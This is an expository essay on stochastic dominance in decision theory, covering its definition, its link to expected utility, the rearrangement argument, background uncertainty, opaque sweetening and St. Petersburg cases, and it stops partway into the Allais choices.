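# Whether rational agents may violate stochastic dominance, and how non-standard risk preferences are detected

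## What stochastic dominance says

One risky option first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome that good or better at every level, and a higher chance at some level. Under the stochastic dominance principle, an agent should never choose an option if another available option dominates it. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, the idea appeared in various forms as early as 1932, but researchers in economics, finance, statistics and several other fields took it up in earnest only from 1969–1970. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls the principle "almost entirely uncontroversial" in normative decision theory.

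### Lotteries, preference and expected utility

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. Outcomes need not be sums of money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors take an outcome to include every fact about the agent's situation that matters to her.

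Decision theorists also describe options by what each one yields in each possible state of the world. For example, cracking another egg into the pan yields a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Anyone who attaches probabilities to the two states can turn this description into a lottery, which gives the chance of a ruined omelette but leaves out which state brings it about.

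Given two options, an agent may prefer one of them or be indifferent between them. An agent who does neither for some pairs of options has incomplete preferences. Theorists nearly always require preferences to be transitive, meaning that an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, must find A at least as good as C.

The standard theory adds a rule for weighing outcomes against their probabilities. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

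EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. She need not maximise her average winnings, because utility need not rise in proportion to money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, her utility function is concave and she is risk-averse, so she will take a sure $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A convex function, on which each extra dollar adds more utility than the last, makes her risk-seeking.

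The formula rests on a few conditions on preference. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent who meets four of them, including transitivity, chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Critics most often attack a condition closely related to the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage used in his own version of the theory. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcomes in some states, those outcomes should not affect which option is preferred. Suppose two bets on a football match pay the same refund if rain stops play. The size of the refund may make both bets more or less attractive, but it should not change which one the agent prefers.

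### The definition

Take two lotteries A and B, and write P(A ≥ x) for the probability that A yields an outcome at least as good as x. Then A stochastically dominates B if

- P(A ≥ x) is at least as great as P(B ≥ x) for every outcome x, and
- P(A ≥ x) is strictly greater than P(B ≥ x) for some outcome x.

Many texts drop the second condition and call the result weak dominance. Under the weak definition, two lotteries with identical probabilities dominate each other, so a rule against choosing dominated options must use the strict definition.

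Economists and statisticians usually write the same thing with cumulative distribution functions. The cumulative distribution function of a lottery over amounts of money gives, for each amount x, the probability of getting x or less. If F is the function for A and G is the function for B, then A dominates B when F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x, with strict inequality for at least one x. The inequality is reversed because F and G give the probability of getting x or less, which is never higher for the better lottery. On a graph, A's curve never rises above B's.

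Tarsney's example of two tickets shows how stochastic dominance differs from a more familiar kind of dominance. Both tickets depend on the same flip of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails, while the Tails ticket pays nothing on heads and $2 on tails.

| Amount x | Chance that the Heads ticket pays at least x | Chance that the Tails ticket pays at least x |
|---|---|---|
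| $0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Tails ticket is never behind in the table and is ahead in the last row, so it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket. It does not statewise dominate it, because statewise dominance requires an option to be at least as good in every state of the world and better in some state with positive probability. If the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays nothing and the Heads ticket pays a dollar. The holder of the Tails ticket may well regret her choice then, but the table compares her chances before the flip, which were no worse with the Tails ticket.

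Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, because an option that does at least as well in every state is at least as likely to reach any given payoff. The tickets show that the reverse fails, but only narrowly. If the Tails ticket instead paid $2 on heads and nothing on tails, it would statewise dominate the Heads ticket, even though its prizes and their probabilities would be unchanged.

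In many pairs of lotteries, neither dominates the other. Compare a sure $1 with an even chance of $3 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, $1.50, and the better chance of reaching $3, but the sure dollar has the better chance of reaching $1. Their cumulative curves cross, and *Betting on Bets* (2026) calls such distributions incomparable. Where averages exist, a higher average is necessary for dominance but not sufficient. Dominance alone is therefore a permissive standard. Tarsney points out that it does not even require a rescuer to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 chance of saving ten, because the second option is slightly more likely to save at least ten.

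### Why every expected-utility agent agrees

Stochastic dominance is important largely because of a theorem that A stochastically dominates B exactly when every agent whose utility increases with the outcome gets a higher expected utility from A than from B. (The theorem excludes lotteries so spread out that the expectations do not exist.) In the ticket example, the Tails ticket has expected utility ½u(0) + ½u(2), and the Heads ticket has ½u(1) + ½u(0). The difference is ½[u(2) − u(1)], which is positive for anyone who prefers $2 to $1, however slightly.

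One half of the general proof shows that universal agreement implies dominance, and Wolitzky (2015) proves it in *Comparing Risky Prospects*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Suppose A does not dominate B, even weakly. Then there is some amount for which B is more likely than A to pay at least that much. A consumer who cares only about getting at least that amount has utility 1 if she gets it and 0 if she does not. Her expected utility from any lottery is her chance of getting it, so she prefers B, and agreement on A is not universal. Her utility function is flat apart from one jump, but a slight enough upward tilt makes it strictly increasing without changing her choice.

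The other half runs from dominance to agreement, and it explains why the theorem holds at all. Draw a prize x from lottery B. Before paying it out, find how far up B's distribution it stands, which is G(x), and pay instead the prize that stands equally far up A's distribution:

y(x) = F⁻¹(G(x))

Because F never lies above G, this prize is never smaller than x. The payments made this way follow A's probabilities exactly. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* (2015), a set of graduate course notes, verifies this for continuous distributions. So receiving A is like receiving B with an occasional top-up, which nobody who likes money would object to. With the coin tickets, the procedure pays $2 whenever the Heads ticket would have paid $1, which gives an even chance of $2 or nothing.

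Lecture notes from Princeton University reach the link between utility and the cumulative curves by calculus. Integrating by parts turns the expected utility of a lottery on the interval from a to b into u(b) − ∫u′(x)F(x)dx. Subtracting the same expression for B leaves

EU(A) − EU(B) = ∫u′(x)[G(x) − F(x)]dx

Here u′ is the extra utility the agent gets from a little more money, and it is positive if more is better. The bracket depends only on the lotteries and is never negative if A dominates B. The sign of the whole expression is then the same for every agent who prefers more money, whatever their other tastes.

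It follows that attitudes to risk drop out. A risk-averse agent has a u′ that falls as x rises, a risk seeker has one that climbs, and the sign of the integral is the same for both. Take the tickets again. With the concave utility √x, the Tails ticket scores about 0.71 and the Heads ticket 0.5. With the convex utility x², the scores are 2 and 0.5. Risk attitudes make a difference only where dominance is silent, as between a sure $1 and an even chance of $2 or nothing. There the first agent takes the dollar and the second takes the gamble, and neither has violated anything. Being fond of long odds is, by this standard, perfectly in order. (A related notion, second-order stochastic dominance, covers whatever all *risk-averse* agents with increasing utility agree on. A risk seeker can go against that one with a clear conscience.)

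### Three kinds of agent

Expected-utility agents never violate dominance when outcomes are ranked by their own preferences. Tarsney notes that, given a fixed ranking of outcomes, an agent can prefer B to A and still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions if and only if A does not dominate B. Some expected-utility agent would therefore make any single choice that respects dominance. An observer can detect other departures from expected utility only from two or more choices that no expected-utility agent would make together, as in the pattern the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953.

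Some agents depart from expected utility theory but still respect stochastic dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a coffee drinker who enjoys each cup as much as the last but will not put a guaranteed minimum at risk without a very valuable upside. He prefers one cup for certain to an even chance of two or none. If his utility rises equally with each cup, expected utility theory requires him to be indifferent. His caution comes from how he combines good and bad possibilities. He can be this cautious and still trade an even chance of two cups or none for an even chance of three or none, as dominance requires. Rank-dependent utility theory, which transforms the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one, describes agents like him. So does risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as an account of rational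 preference. Tarsney reports that both theories satisfy dominance.

Dominance violators go further and prefer the dominated lottery itself. For example, someone might enjoy gambling so much that he gives up a sure $1 for an even chance of $1 or nothing. No convex utility function for money explains this choice, because the gamble offers no prize larger than $1. Other people violate dominance because they mishandle probabilities, even though they don't enjoy gambling. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological model of how people actually choose, allowed such violations and was revised largely for that reason. Newer models can have the same problem. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) studies a class of preferences for which an increasing utility function does not guarantee that the agent respects dominance.

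The last two kinds of agent are different, though they are easy to confuse because both break with the standard theory. An argument against the man with the sure dollar may not apply to the coffee drinker, and evidence that people are not expected-utility maximisers doesn't by itself show that they choose dominated options.

### Describing and ranking the outcomes

The definition compares chances of doing "at least as well as x", so applying it requires saying what the outcomes are and which are better. This is easy to overlook when the outcomes are sums of money, as in the tickets example, where they are $0, $1 and $2 and more is better. But the person choosing might rather win nothing with a Heads ticket than win nothing with a Tails ticket. Tarsney replies that the values of the payoffs should then include this difference, in which case the Tails ticket no longer dominates. The man who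 passed up a sure dollar might likewise protest that he chose a chance of a dollar together with the thrill of the flip. Whether the description of an outcome may include surprise and similar feelings is disputed. The dispute matters because any violation disappears if the outcomes are described generously enough.

Stochastic dominance depends only on the order of the outcomes. It doesn't matter whether the Tails ticket pays $2 or $2 million, or whether the prizes are dollars or holidays, as long as the order of preference stays the same. But the usual definition requires that any two outcomes be comparable. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, imagines a writer who wants good espresso and a calm room, but considers neither better than the other, nor the two equally good. One café offers both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise closed, which costs her most of her writing day. A second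 café offers both, only the espresso, or only the calm, with probability 1/3 each. The first café is more likely to provide both, and each café has a 2/3 chance of providing something at least as good as the espresso alone. The same is true for the calm alone. The first café therefore dominates under the usual definition, even though it has a 1/3 chance of the worst outcome and the second has none.

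The problem is that no single outcome marks the threshold "at least one of the two good things", which the second café is certain to meet but the first may not. Russell's first repair is to compare the lotteries on every such threshold, including those that fall between outcomes. His final definition depends on whether the outcomes of the two lotteries can be paired off, with their probabilities intact, so that one lottery's outcome is never worse than the other's. For money and anything else that real numbers can rank, these definitions are all equivalent to the usual one.

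## The arguments that dominance binds every rational agent, and the cases that test them

Expected-utility agents respect stochastic dominance, but that alone cannot persuade anyone who doubts that rational agents must maximise expected utility. The usual argument for the principle assumes less. It involves rearranging the dominated gamble's prizes among the states of the world until the other gamble does better state by state, and it assumes that the rearranged gamble is exactly as good as the original. Tarsney credits the argument to the philosophers Kenny Easwaran, who published it in 2014, and Ralf Bader, who took it up in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

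### The rearrangement argument

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) starts from two gambles on a fair coin. The table adds a third, gamble B with its prizes swapped.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $2 |
| B | $1 | $3 |
| B swapped | $3 | $1 |

A stochastically dominates B but does not statewise dominate it, because B pays a dollar more on tails. A does statewise dominate the swapped version of B. The argument then takes three steps.

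1. A pays more than B swapped however the coin lands, so A is better than B swapped.
2. B swapped offers the same prizes as B with the same probabilities, so the two are equally good.
3. Therefore A is better than B.

The same method works for longer lists of prizes. We divide the possibilities into equally likely states, choosing the number of states so that each prize in either gamble fills a whole number of them. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, six states are enough. We then list A's prizes from worst to best, one per state, and list B's beside them in the same order. If A dominates B, each prize in A's list is at least as good as the one beside it in B's. If A's prize were worse at some place where B's prize is x, B's list would have prizes at least as good as x from that place on, while A's would have them only from a later place, if at all. B would then have a better chance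 of yielding at least x, which dominance rules out. Matching the lists line by line therefore gives a rearranged B that is worse than A in some states and better in none.

Gambles with continuous ranges of prizes cannot be divided into finitely many equal states. When the prizes are money, the top-up construction, which pays the prize at the same quantile of A's distribution, achieves the same result.

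Prizes can be listed from worst to best only if the agent can rank them all. Russell points out that Easwaran proved only that two gambles with the same probabilities (and separate, countable prizes) are always rearrangements of each other, which is less than the argument needs. Easwaran asserted that the claim about dominance followed, and Bader and Tarsney repeated it. The claim fails for the writer choosing between two cafés, because no rearrangement removes the first café's chance of the worst outcome, which the second café never gives her. Russell's final definition includes the pairing, so the rearrangement always exists and the argument works.

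### The premise that only probabilities matter

Few people dispute the first step, and the third needs only transitivity. The second step relies on the premise, which Russell calls Stochasticism, that two prospects with the same probability distribution over outcomes are equally good.

Simple counterexamples to stochastic dominance fail because they leave out part of what matters about the outcomes. If rain and sunshine are equally likely, an umbrella that arrives only when it rains has the same probability as one that arrives only when it is sunny, yet nobody is indifferent between them. The outcomes differ because the first umbrella keeps its owner dry, while the second only has to be carried about in the sun. Tarsney's reply about the Heads and Tails tickets covers such cases, since whatever matters about a payoff belongs in its value.

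Regret is harder to handle this way. Somebody who picks gamble A and sees the coin land tails knows that B would have paid her a dollar more. She could never have that thought about B swapped, although it offers the same prizes as B with the same chances. If she dreads such thoughts, she cares which prizes the two gambles pay on the same coin result, and Stochasticism forbids this unless the regret counts as part of the outcome. The same reply can protect the premise here, but only by describing outcomes so generously that any violation could be made to disappear.

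Tarsney's second argument, which does not rely on states, is that someone who chooses a dominated option cannot justify preferring it to the dominant one by how well it might turn out. The dominant option is at least as likely to give her something as good as any result she hopes for, and no more likely to give her something as bad as any result she wants to avoid. This is persuasive as long as all her reasons come from how well things might turn out. A person who wants to be surprised has another kind of reason, at least if the outcomes do not already include the surprise.

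Anyone who applies the principle must also decide which probabilities to use. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that he would also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose she is never wrong. If the probabilities are conditional on the choice, taking only the closed box gives a sure $1 million and taking both gives a sure $1,000, so taking both is dominated. But the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so if the probabilities reflect only what the choice causes, taking both always adds $1,000 and is the dominant option. Tarsney comments that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which probabilities are relevant, but agree that nobody should choose an option that is dominated under the relevant probabilities.

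Russell lists the philosophers who reject Stochasticism outright. They reject it in cases where the agent cannot rank some of the prizes and in cases that involve infinite values.

### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

Tarsney proposes that stochastic dominance is the only requirement of rational choice, so that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. Nearly everyone else who accepts stochastic dominance treats it as one requirement among several.

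Tarsney wants to avoid an awkward consequence of maximising expected value. Nick Bostrom has estimated that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. An agent who maximises the expected number of lives would therefore choose a minute reduction in the risk of extinction over saving billions of people for certain, even when her chance of making any difference is around 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney thinks she may take such a long shot but need not. An expected-utility theorist can agree with him by giving the agent a utility function that flattens out as the number of lives grows. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions allow every increasing utility function, including absurd ones, so they do not even require her to save 1,000 people for sure rather than take a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001.

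Dominance alone is just as permissive. The sure rescue does not dominate the long shot, because only the long shot has any chance of saving 1,001 people. On Tarsney's theory, she may therefore leave a thousand people to near-certain death for a slim chance of saving one more. This is the obvious objection to treating dominance as a sufficient test of rational choice. Tarsney answers that real agents are uncertain about much besides the option in front of them, and that this uncertainty changes which options are dominated.

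### How background uncertainty creates dominance

Suppose an agent can do nothing, or can take a gamble that saves two lives with probability 0.5 and causes one death with probability 0.5. The gamble saves a net half a life on average. Neither option dominates the other, because the gamble might cause a death but is also the only way to save two people.

Now suppose she cares about the total number of lives saved, and that events she cannot influence also contribute to this total. This background contribution is independent of her choice and of how the gamble turns out. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it is always a whole number, and let p(k) be the probability that it equals k. The most likely value is 0, and each value further from 0, in either direction, is 0.8 times as likely as the one before.

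Take any target total x. The gamble helps her reach it if the background falls one or two lives short and she then saves two people, which has probability ½[p(x − 1) + p(x − 2)]. The gamble hurts if the background lands exactly on x and she then causes a death, which has probability ½p(x). So the gamble improves her chance of reaching x whenever

p(x) < p(x − 1) + p(x − 2)

When x is above 0, the inequality holds because x − 1 is more likely than x. When x is 0 or below, the two terms on the right are 0.8 and 0.64 times p(x), totalling 1.44 times p(x). The inequality therefore holds for every target, and the gamble dominates.

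| Total of at least | Chance if she does nothing | Chance if she gambles |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| −2 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.070 |

The spread has to be wide enough. If each step were only half as likely as the one before, the terms on the right would come to 0.75 times p(x) for totals at or below 0, and dominance would disappear. (The cut-off is a ratio of about 0.62.)

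Tarsney uses continuous distributions to measure how closely stochastic dominance follows expected value. In one example, the background uncertainty has a double-exponential distribution with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. An option causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.25, and it dominates inaction when p exceeds about 0.2523. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.00025, but the option dominates inaction only when p exceeds about 0.0030, more than ten times as much. So even with this modest uncertainty, dominance requires the agent to follow expected value almost exactly when the possible gain is two lives, but leaves her considerable freedom when it is a very unlikely 2,000.

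The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, found the phenomenon independently and proved a general theorem. If two gambles X and Y have finite expectations and X has the higher one, then there is a random variable Z, independent of both, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. For any finite set of gambles with different expectations and tails that are not too heavy, adding a single Z makes each gamble stochastically dominate those with lower expectations.

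Their proof begins with the integral that links expected utility to the cumulative curves, with u′ set to 1. A higher expectation then means that X's curve lies below Y's on average, though the curves may cross. Adding independent noise replaces the gap at each point with a weighted average of the gaps around it. If the noise is spread widely, this average is positive near the middle. The hard part is making the average positive everywhere, including far out in the tails.

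Bounded noise generally cannot do this. In the whole-number example, a lowest possible background value would have positive probability and nothing below it, so the inequality would fail there. Normal noise has no lowest value, but it fails too. Far down its lower tail, each further step cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last, until the two terms on the right add up to less than p(x). Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz therefore mix normal noise with a small probability of noise with thicker tails. The background risk need not be enormous. In two examples with small gambles, a standard deviation of $3,525 or $4,551 is enough, and they compare this with the risk people already face from unemployment or falling house prices.

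### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a suitable Z exists for any such pair of gambles, but not that an actual agent faces one. For the result to apply to her, her background uncertainty must have thick tails toward both disaster and success and be independent of what she does, and she must care about the sum of the background and her own contribution.

Tarsney makes a good case that the tails are thick, at least for an agent who cares about all the value in the universe. If they were thin, she would have to be ever more confident, as the quantities grew, that the universe contains one amount of value rather than a very slightly different one, and nobody has evidence that precise. An agent who is unsure which distribution is correct should also average over the candidates, and the average has tails as thick as the thickest among them. But the universe may well be infinite,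 in which case two extra lives might make no difference to the total. Tarsney acknowledges this problem and largely leaves it to future work on how to compare infinite worlds.

Tarsney defends the importance of the background with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 0.1 chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Tarsney thinks he may choose either. In a second version, a box will later give Methuselah a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, drawn from a very wide distribution. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any total he might name, and it seems clear that he should take it. For a utilitarian deciding whether to fund a risky project, the welfare of creatures in distant galaxies has the same role as the box.

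The story works for Methuselah because he will live through the total himself. It works for the utilitarian only if she values totals. Someone who wants her own action to do good, and has no particular interest in the sum of that good and the value in the far galaxies, has no background payoff to add. Tarsney's result does not constrain her, and she still faces the case of the thousand people and the 0.01 chance.

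For agents who do value totals, the worry may instead be that dominance demands too much. Tarsney shows that a possible benefit below a certain probability cannot make an option dominant, however large the benefit. The threshold is roughly one divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. If the spread is a billion lives or more, which he considers conservative, the threshold is at most around one in a billion, and some gambles with a one-in-a-million chance of doing any good may become compulsory. Tarsney accepts this because he thinks the argument for dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities, so he would count such a result as a discovery rather than a problem for the theory.

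Even with plenty of background uncertainty, a theory that only excludes dominated options is permissive in a further way. Expected utility theory requires an agent's choices to fit together, but this theory assesses each choice separately. It therefore allows pairs of choices that no single utility function could produce, even where a sequence of such choices would lose the agent money. An expected-utility theorist can accept all the claims about background uncertainty and keep her other requirements. Tarsney himself describes this more modest position as an "add-on" to the standard theory. It provides most of the practical benefit without the claim that avoiding dominated options is enough for rationality.

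### Opaque sweetening

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare published a puzzle about prizes that the agent cannot rank. A pair of careers that Francis and Gustafsson use illustrates it well. A woman could become a lawyer, which would pay better, or a poet, which would be more fulfilling. She has no preference between them, but she is not indifferent either. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the salary of one career would make her prefer it, and it doesn't.

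Two closed boxes each contain a contract. A fair coin has decided which contract went into which box, and somebody has added a dollar to the salary in the right-hand one. (The dollar is the sweetening, and the boxes are opaque.)

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Lawyer | Poet |
| Right box | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Each box gives her a 0.5 chance of something at least as good as the plain lawyer's contract and a 0.5 chance of something at least as good as the plain poet's contract. Only the right box gives her a chance of a sweetened contract. The right box therefore stochastically dominates the left, so she ought to prefer it.

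Yet however the coin landed, she does not prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left. If it landed heads, the right box would make her a poet with an extra dollar and the left a lawyer. If it landed tails, the right box would make her a lawyer with an extra dollar and the left a poet. Francis and Gustafsson call the principle behind this reasoning Statewise Maximality. If, in every state, an agent may rationally lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over another's, then she may also rationally lack a preference for the first gamble over the second. On this principle, she may take either box.

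The rearrangement argument supports dominance. If we swap the contents of the right box, so that it holds the sweetened lawyer's contract on heads and the sweetened poet's contract on tails, it beats the left box in both states. Russell's correction to the definition makes no difference here, because the right box holds a sweetened version of every contract in the left. Anyone who permits choosing the left box must therefore deny that the swap leaves the right box as good as it was.

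Miriam Schoenfield did deny this in 2014, and Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a similar position the same year. As Francis and Gustafsson reconstruct Schoenfield's reasoning, rules for choosing gambles are meant to help people get better outcomes. The woman knows that the right box will not give her anything better than the left box would have, so a concern for outcomes cannot justify a rule that forbids the left box. Hare discusses a related argument that appeals to deference. The woman knows that she would not prefer the right box if she could see into both, so surely she may adopt that attitude now.

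Deferring to one's informed self in this way goes wrong in simpler cases. Suppose one ticket pays the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, and a second ticket does the reverse. The agent should be indifferent between them now, even though she knows she will prefer one once she has seen the coin. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, but it may still be irrational to bet. A defender of the left box therefore has to explain why the agent may defer to her informed self when that self lacks a preference, but may not in these other cases. Francis and Gustafsson find no good explanation.

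Schoenfield's appeal to outcomes is harder to dismiss. Bader tried to do so by showing that it leads to cyclic preferences. If states in which the agent has no preference don't count, the choice should depend only on the remaining states. According to Francis and Gustafsson, Bader's published example doesn't quite produce a cycle. They supply one that does, using three equally likely states. Here L+ is the lawyer's contract with a dollar added, L is the plain lawyer's contract, and P is the poet's contract.

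| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | L+ | P | L |
| G₂ | L | L+ | P |
| G₃ | P | L | L+ |

In state 1, the agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s. In the other two states, she compares a lawyer's contract with a poet's and has no preference. If those two states don't matter, she must prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, she must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. Her preferences then form a cycle, even though all three gambles give her the same chance of each outcome.

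Strictly, this refutes a stronger principle than the one Schoenfield needs. Statewise Maximality permits the woman to lack a preference but never requires her to have one, so it does not generate the circle. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the reasoning behind the permission, if sound, would also support the stronger principle. That seems fair against someone who treats the undecided states as neutral. A defender could decline to say how such states weigh against others, but would then need another explanation of why the left box is permissible.

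In their own account, caring about outcomes depends on the reasons behind her preferences. On heads the left box gives her the better-paid career, and on tails the right box does, with a dollar more. Each box also gives her the most fulfilling career on one of the two coin results. Fulfilment therefore cancels out, and so does the difference in salary, except for the extra dollar, which favours the right box. Schoenfield's argument leaves this dollar out because it uses only her preferences between complete outcomes.

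The same oversight would cause problems in other cases. Suppose one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The uncertain job averages $150,000 and 30 days, both less than the certain job offers. A candidate who values money and holidays linearly would sensibly prefer the certain job, even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the packages she might draw.

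### Deriving the dominance verdict from simpler cases

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the right box. They assume transitivity, the sure-thing principle, and a limited version of the idea that only probabilities matter. Under this limited version, if X is at least as good as Y in every respect that the agent cares about, she should be indifferent between getting X on heads and Y on tails and getting Y on heads and X on tails. This does not apply to the lawyer and poet case, where each career is better in one respect.

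The argument connects the two careers through a third job, stacking shelves, which pays less than poetry and fulfils her less than law. The limited assumption covers coin flips between law and shelves, and between poetry and shelves. The argument then uses four gambles on a die.

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Lawyer | Poet | Shelves |
| G₂ | Shelves | Poet | Lawyer |
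| G₃ | Poet | Shelves | Lawyer |
| G₄ | Poet | Lawyer | Shelves |

G₁ and G₂ give the same prize if the die shows 3 or 4, so by the sure-thing principle she can ignore that possibility. Otherwise, each gives an even chance of law or shelves, with the prizes swapped, so she is indifferent between them. The same reasoning makes her indifferent between G₂ and G₃, which swap only poetry and shelves, and between G₃ and G₄, which swap only shelves and law. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. These two give the same prize on 5 or 6, so she can ignore that possibility too. She is therefore indifferent between getting law on 1 or 2 and poetry on 3 or 4, and getting the reverse.

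The rearrangement argument depends on this swap. She is indifferent between the left box and a box that holds the poet's contract on heads and the lawyer's on tails. The right box is the same as this rearranged box but with a dollar added in each state, so she prefers the right box to the left.

A defender of Statewise Maximality can reject one of the assumptions. Rejecting the limited principle about coin flips would mean caring which side of a coin delivers the better of two perfectly comparable jobs, which would undermine most reasoning with probabilities. Rejecting transitivity is possible, but Ryan Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) that intransitive preferences expose an agent to a more serious kind of exploitation than incomplete ones do. Of the assumptions, the sure-thing principle has the most opponents. Lara Buchak rejects it for reasons unrelated to careers,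 and someone who agrees with her will want a different argument for the right box. The puzzle arises only if a rational agent may have incomplete preferences, which Francis and Gustafsson think is far from clear.

### Unbounded utilities

In the St. Petersburg game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. A ticket pays $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 if the first heads comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds a dollar to the expected payout, so the expectation is infinite. Dominance can still help an agent choose between such tickets. Tarsney observes that a ticket with every prize a dollar larger would also have an infinite expectation, but it would dominate the original and a sensible agent would pick it.

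Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne describe a case with a stranger result. Two St. Petersburg tickets are arranged so that each pays its minimum of $2 exactly when the other pays more. A contract that pays the average of the two gives $3 with probability 1/2, $5 with probability 1/4, $9 with probability 1/8 and so on, which is a dollar more than a St. Petersburg ticket pays at each probability. Stochastic dominance therefore ranks the average of two equally good tickets above either one. Lauwers and Vallentyne count this against stochastic dominance. Tarsney thinks they are relying on an intuition from finite gambles, where averaging cannot have this effect.

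A more serious conflict appears in Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*. They describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, without limit. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected payouts, and she respects dominance for all gambles. Suppose the casino cut the game off after n tosses and paid nothing if heads had not appeared. The expected payout would be

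½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + … + (½)ⁿ × $2ⁿ = $n

The full ticket pays at least as much as the shortened one in every case and more in some, so it is worth more than $n to her. Since n can be any number, the full ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay only a finite sum.

Russell and Isaacs use the name Countable Sure Thing Principle for an extension of the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory. Suppose the possibilities are divided into a list of cases, perhaps an infinite one, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each case, and better given some case, then it should be better overall. With finitely many cases, this amounts to Savage's principle.

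Give Lin a choice between two St. Petersburg tickets, A and B, which depend on separate coins. Suppose coin A first lands heads on toss n. Ticket A is then worth exactly $2ⁿ. This reveals nothing about coin B, so ticket B is still worth more to her than any finite sum, and she prefers B. The same holds for every n. By the Countable Sure Thing Principle, she must prefer B to A before either coin is tossed. But she could equally well have divided the possibilities according to when coin B first lands heads. Given each of those cases she prefers A to B, so she must prefer A to B overall. She cannot do both. (One half of the reasoning would already be bad enough, since the tickets have identical probabilities and ought to be equally good.)

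So an agent who values money without limit, as Lin does, cannot both respect dominance for infinite gambles and satisfy the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Giving up dominance would be odd, because Lin would have to hold that the full ticket is no better than some shortened version of it, although the full ticket never pays less and might pay more.

One could instead keep the sure-thing principle for finite lists of cases and drop it for infinite ones. Russell and Isaacs reply that the usual reasons for the finite version apply equally to the infinite one. New information can lead an agent who violates either version into a plan that was worse from the start than another she could have followed. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary. Their reply will not persuade those who reject the finite principle too, or who think that rationality governs single choices and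 not plans.

Russell and Isaacs blame Lin's preferences. If her utility for money had an upper limit, the ticket would have a definite expected utility below that limit. Ticket A would then be worth more to her than ticket B once coin A had landed heads late enough, so she would no longer prefer B in every case. Russell and Isaacs require every gamble to be worth exactly as much as some possible outcome could be, but they do not conclude that infinite utilities are irrational as such. The St. Petersburg ticket fails this requirement for Lin because any finite sum is worth less to her than the ticket, and anything she values above all finite sums is worth more.

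## Probability weighting that breaks dominance, and weighting that respects it

Expected utility theory weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Many people make choices that do not fit this rule, and theorists have tried to accommodate these choices by replacing the probabilities with other weights. Whether the resulting theory respects stochastic dominance depends on which probabilities it transforms.

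### The Allais choices

Allais's pattern involves two separate choices, one between L₁ and L₂ and one between L₃ and L₄. In the usual dollar version, a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L₂ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₃ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₄ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

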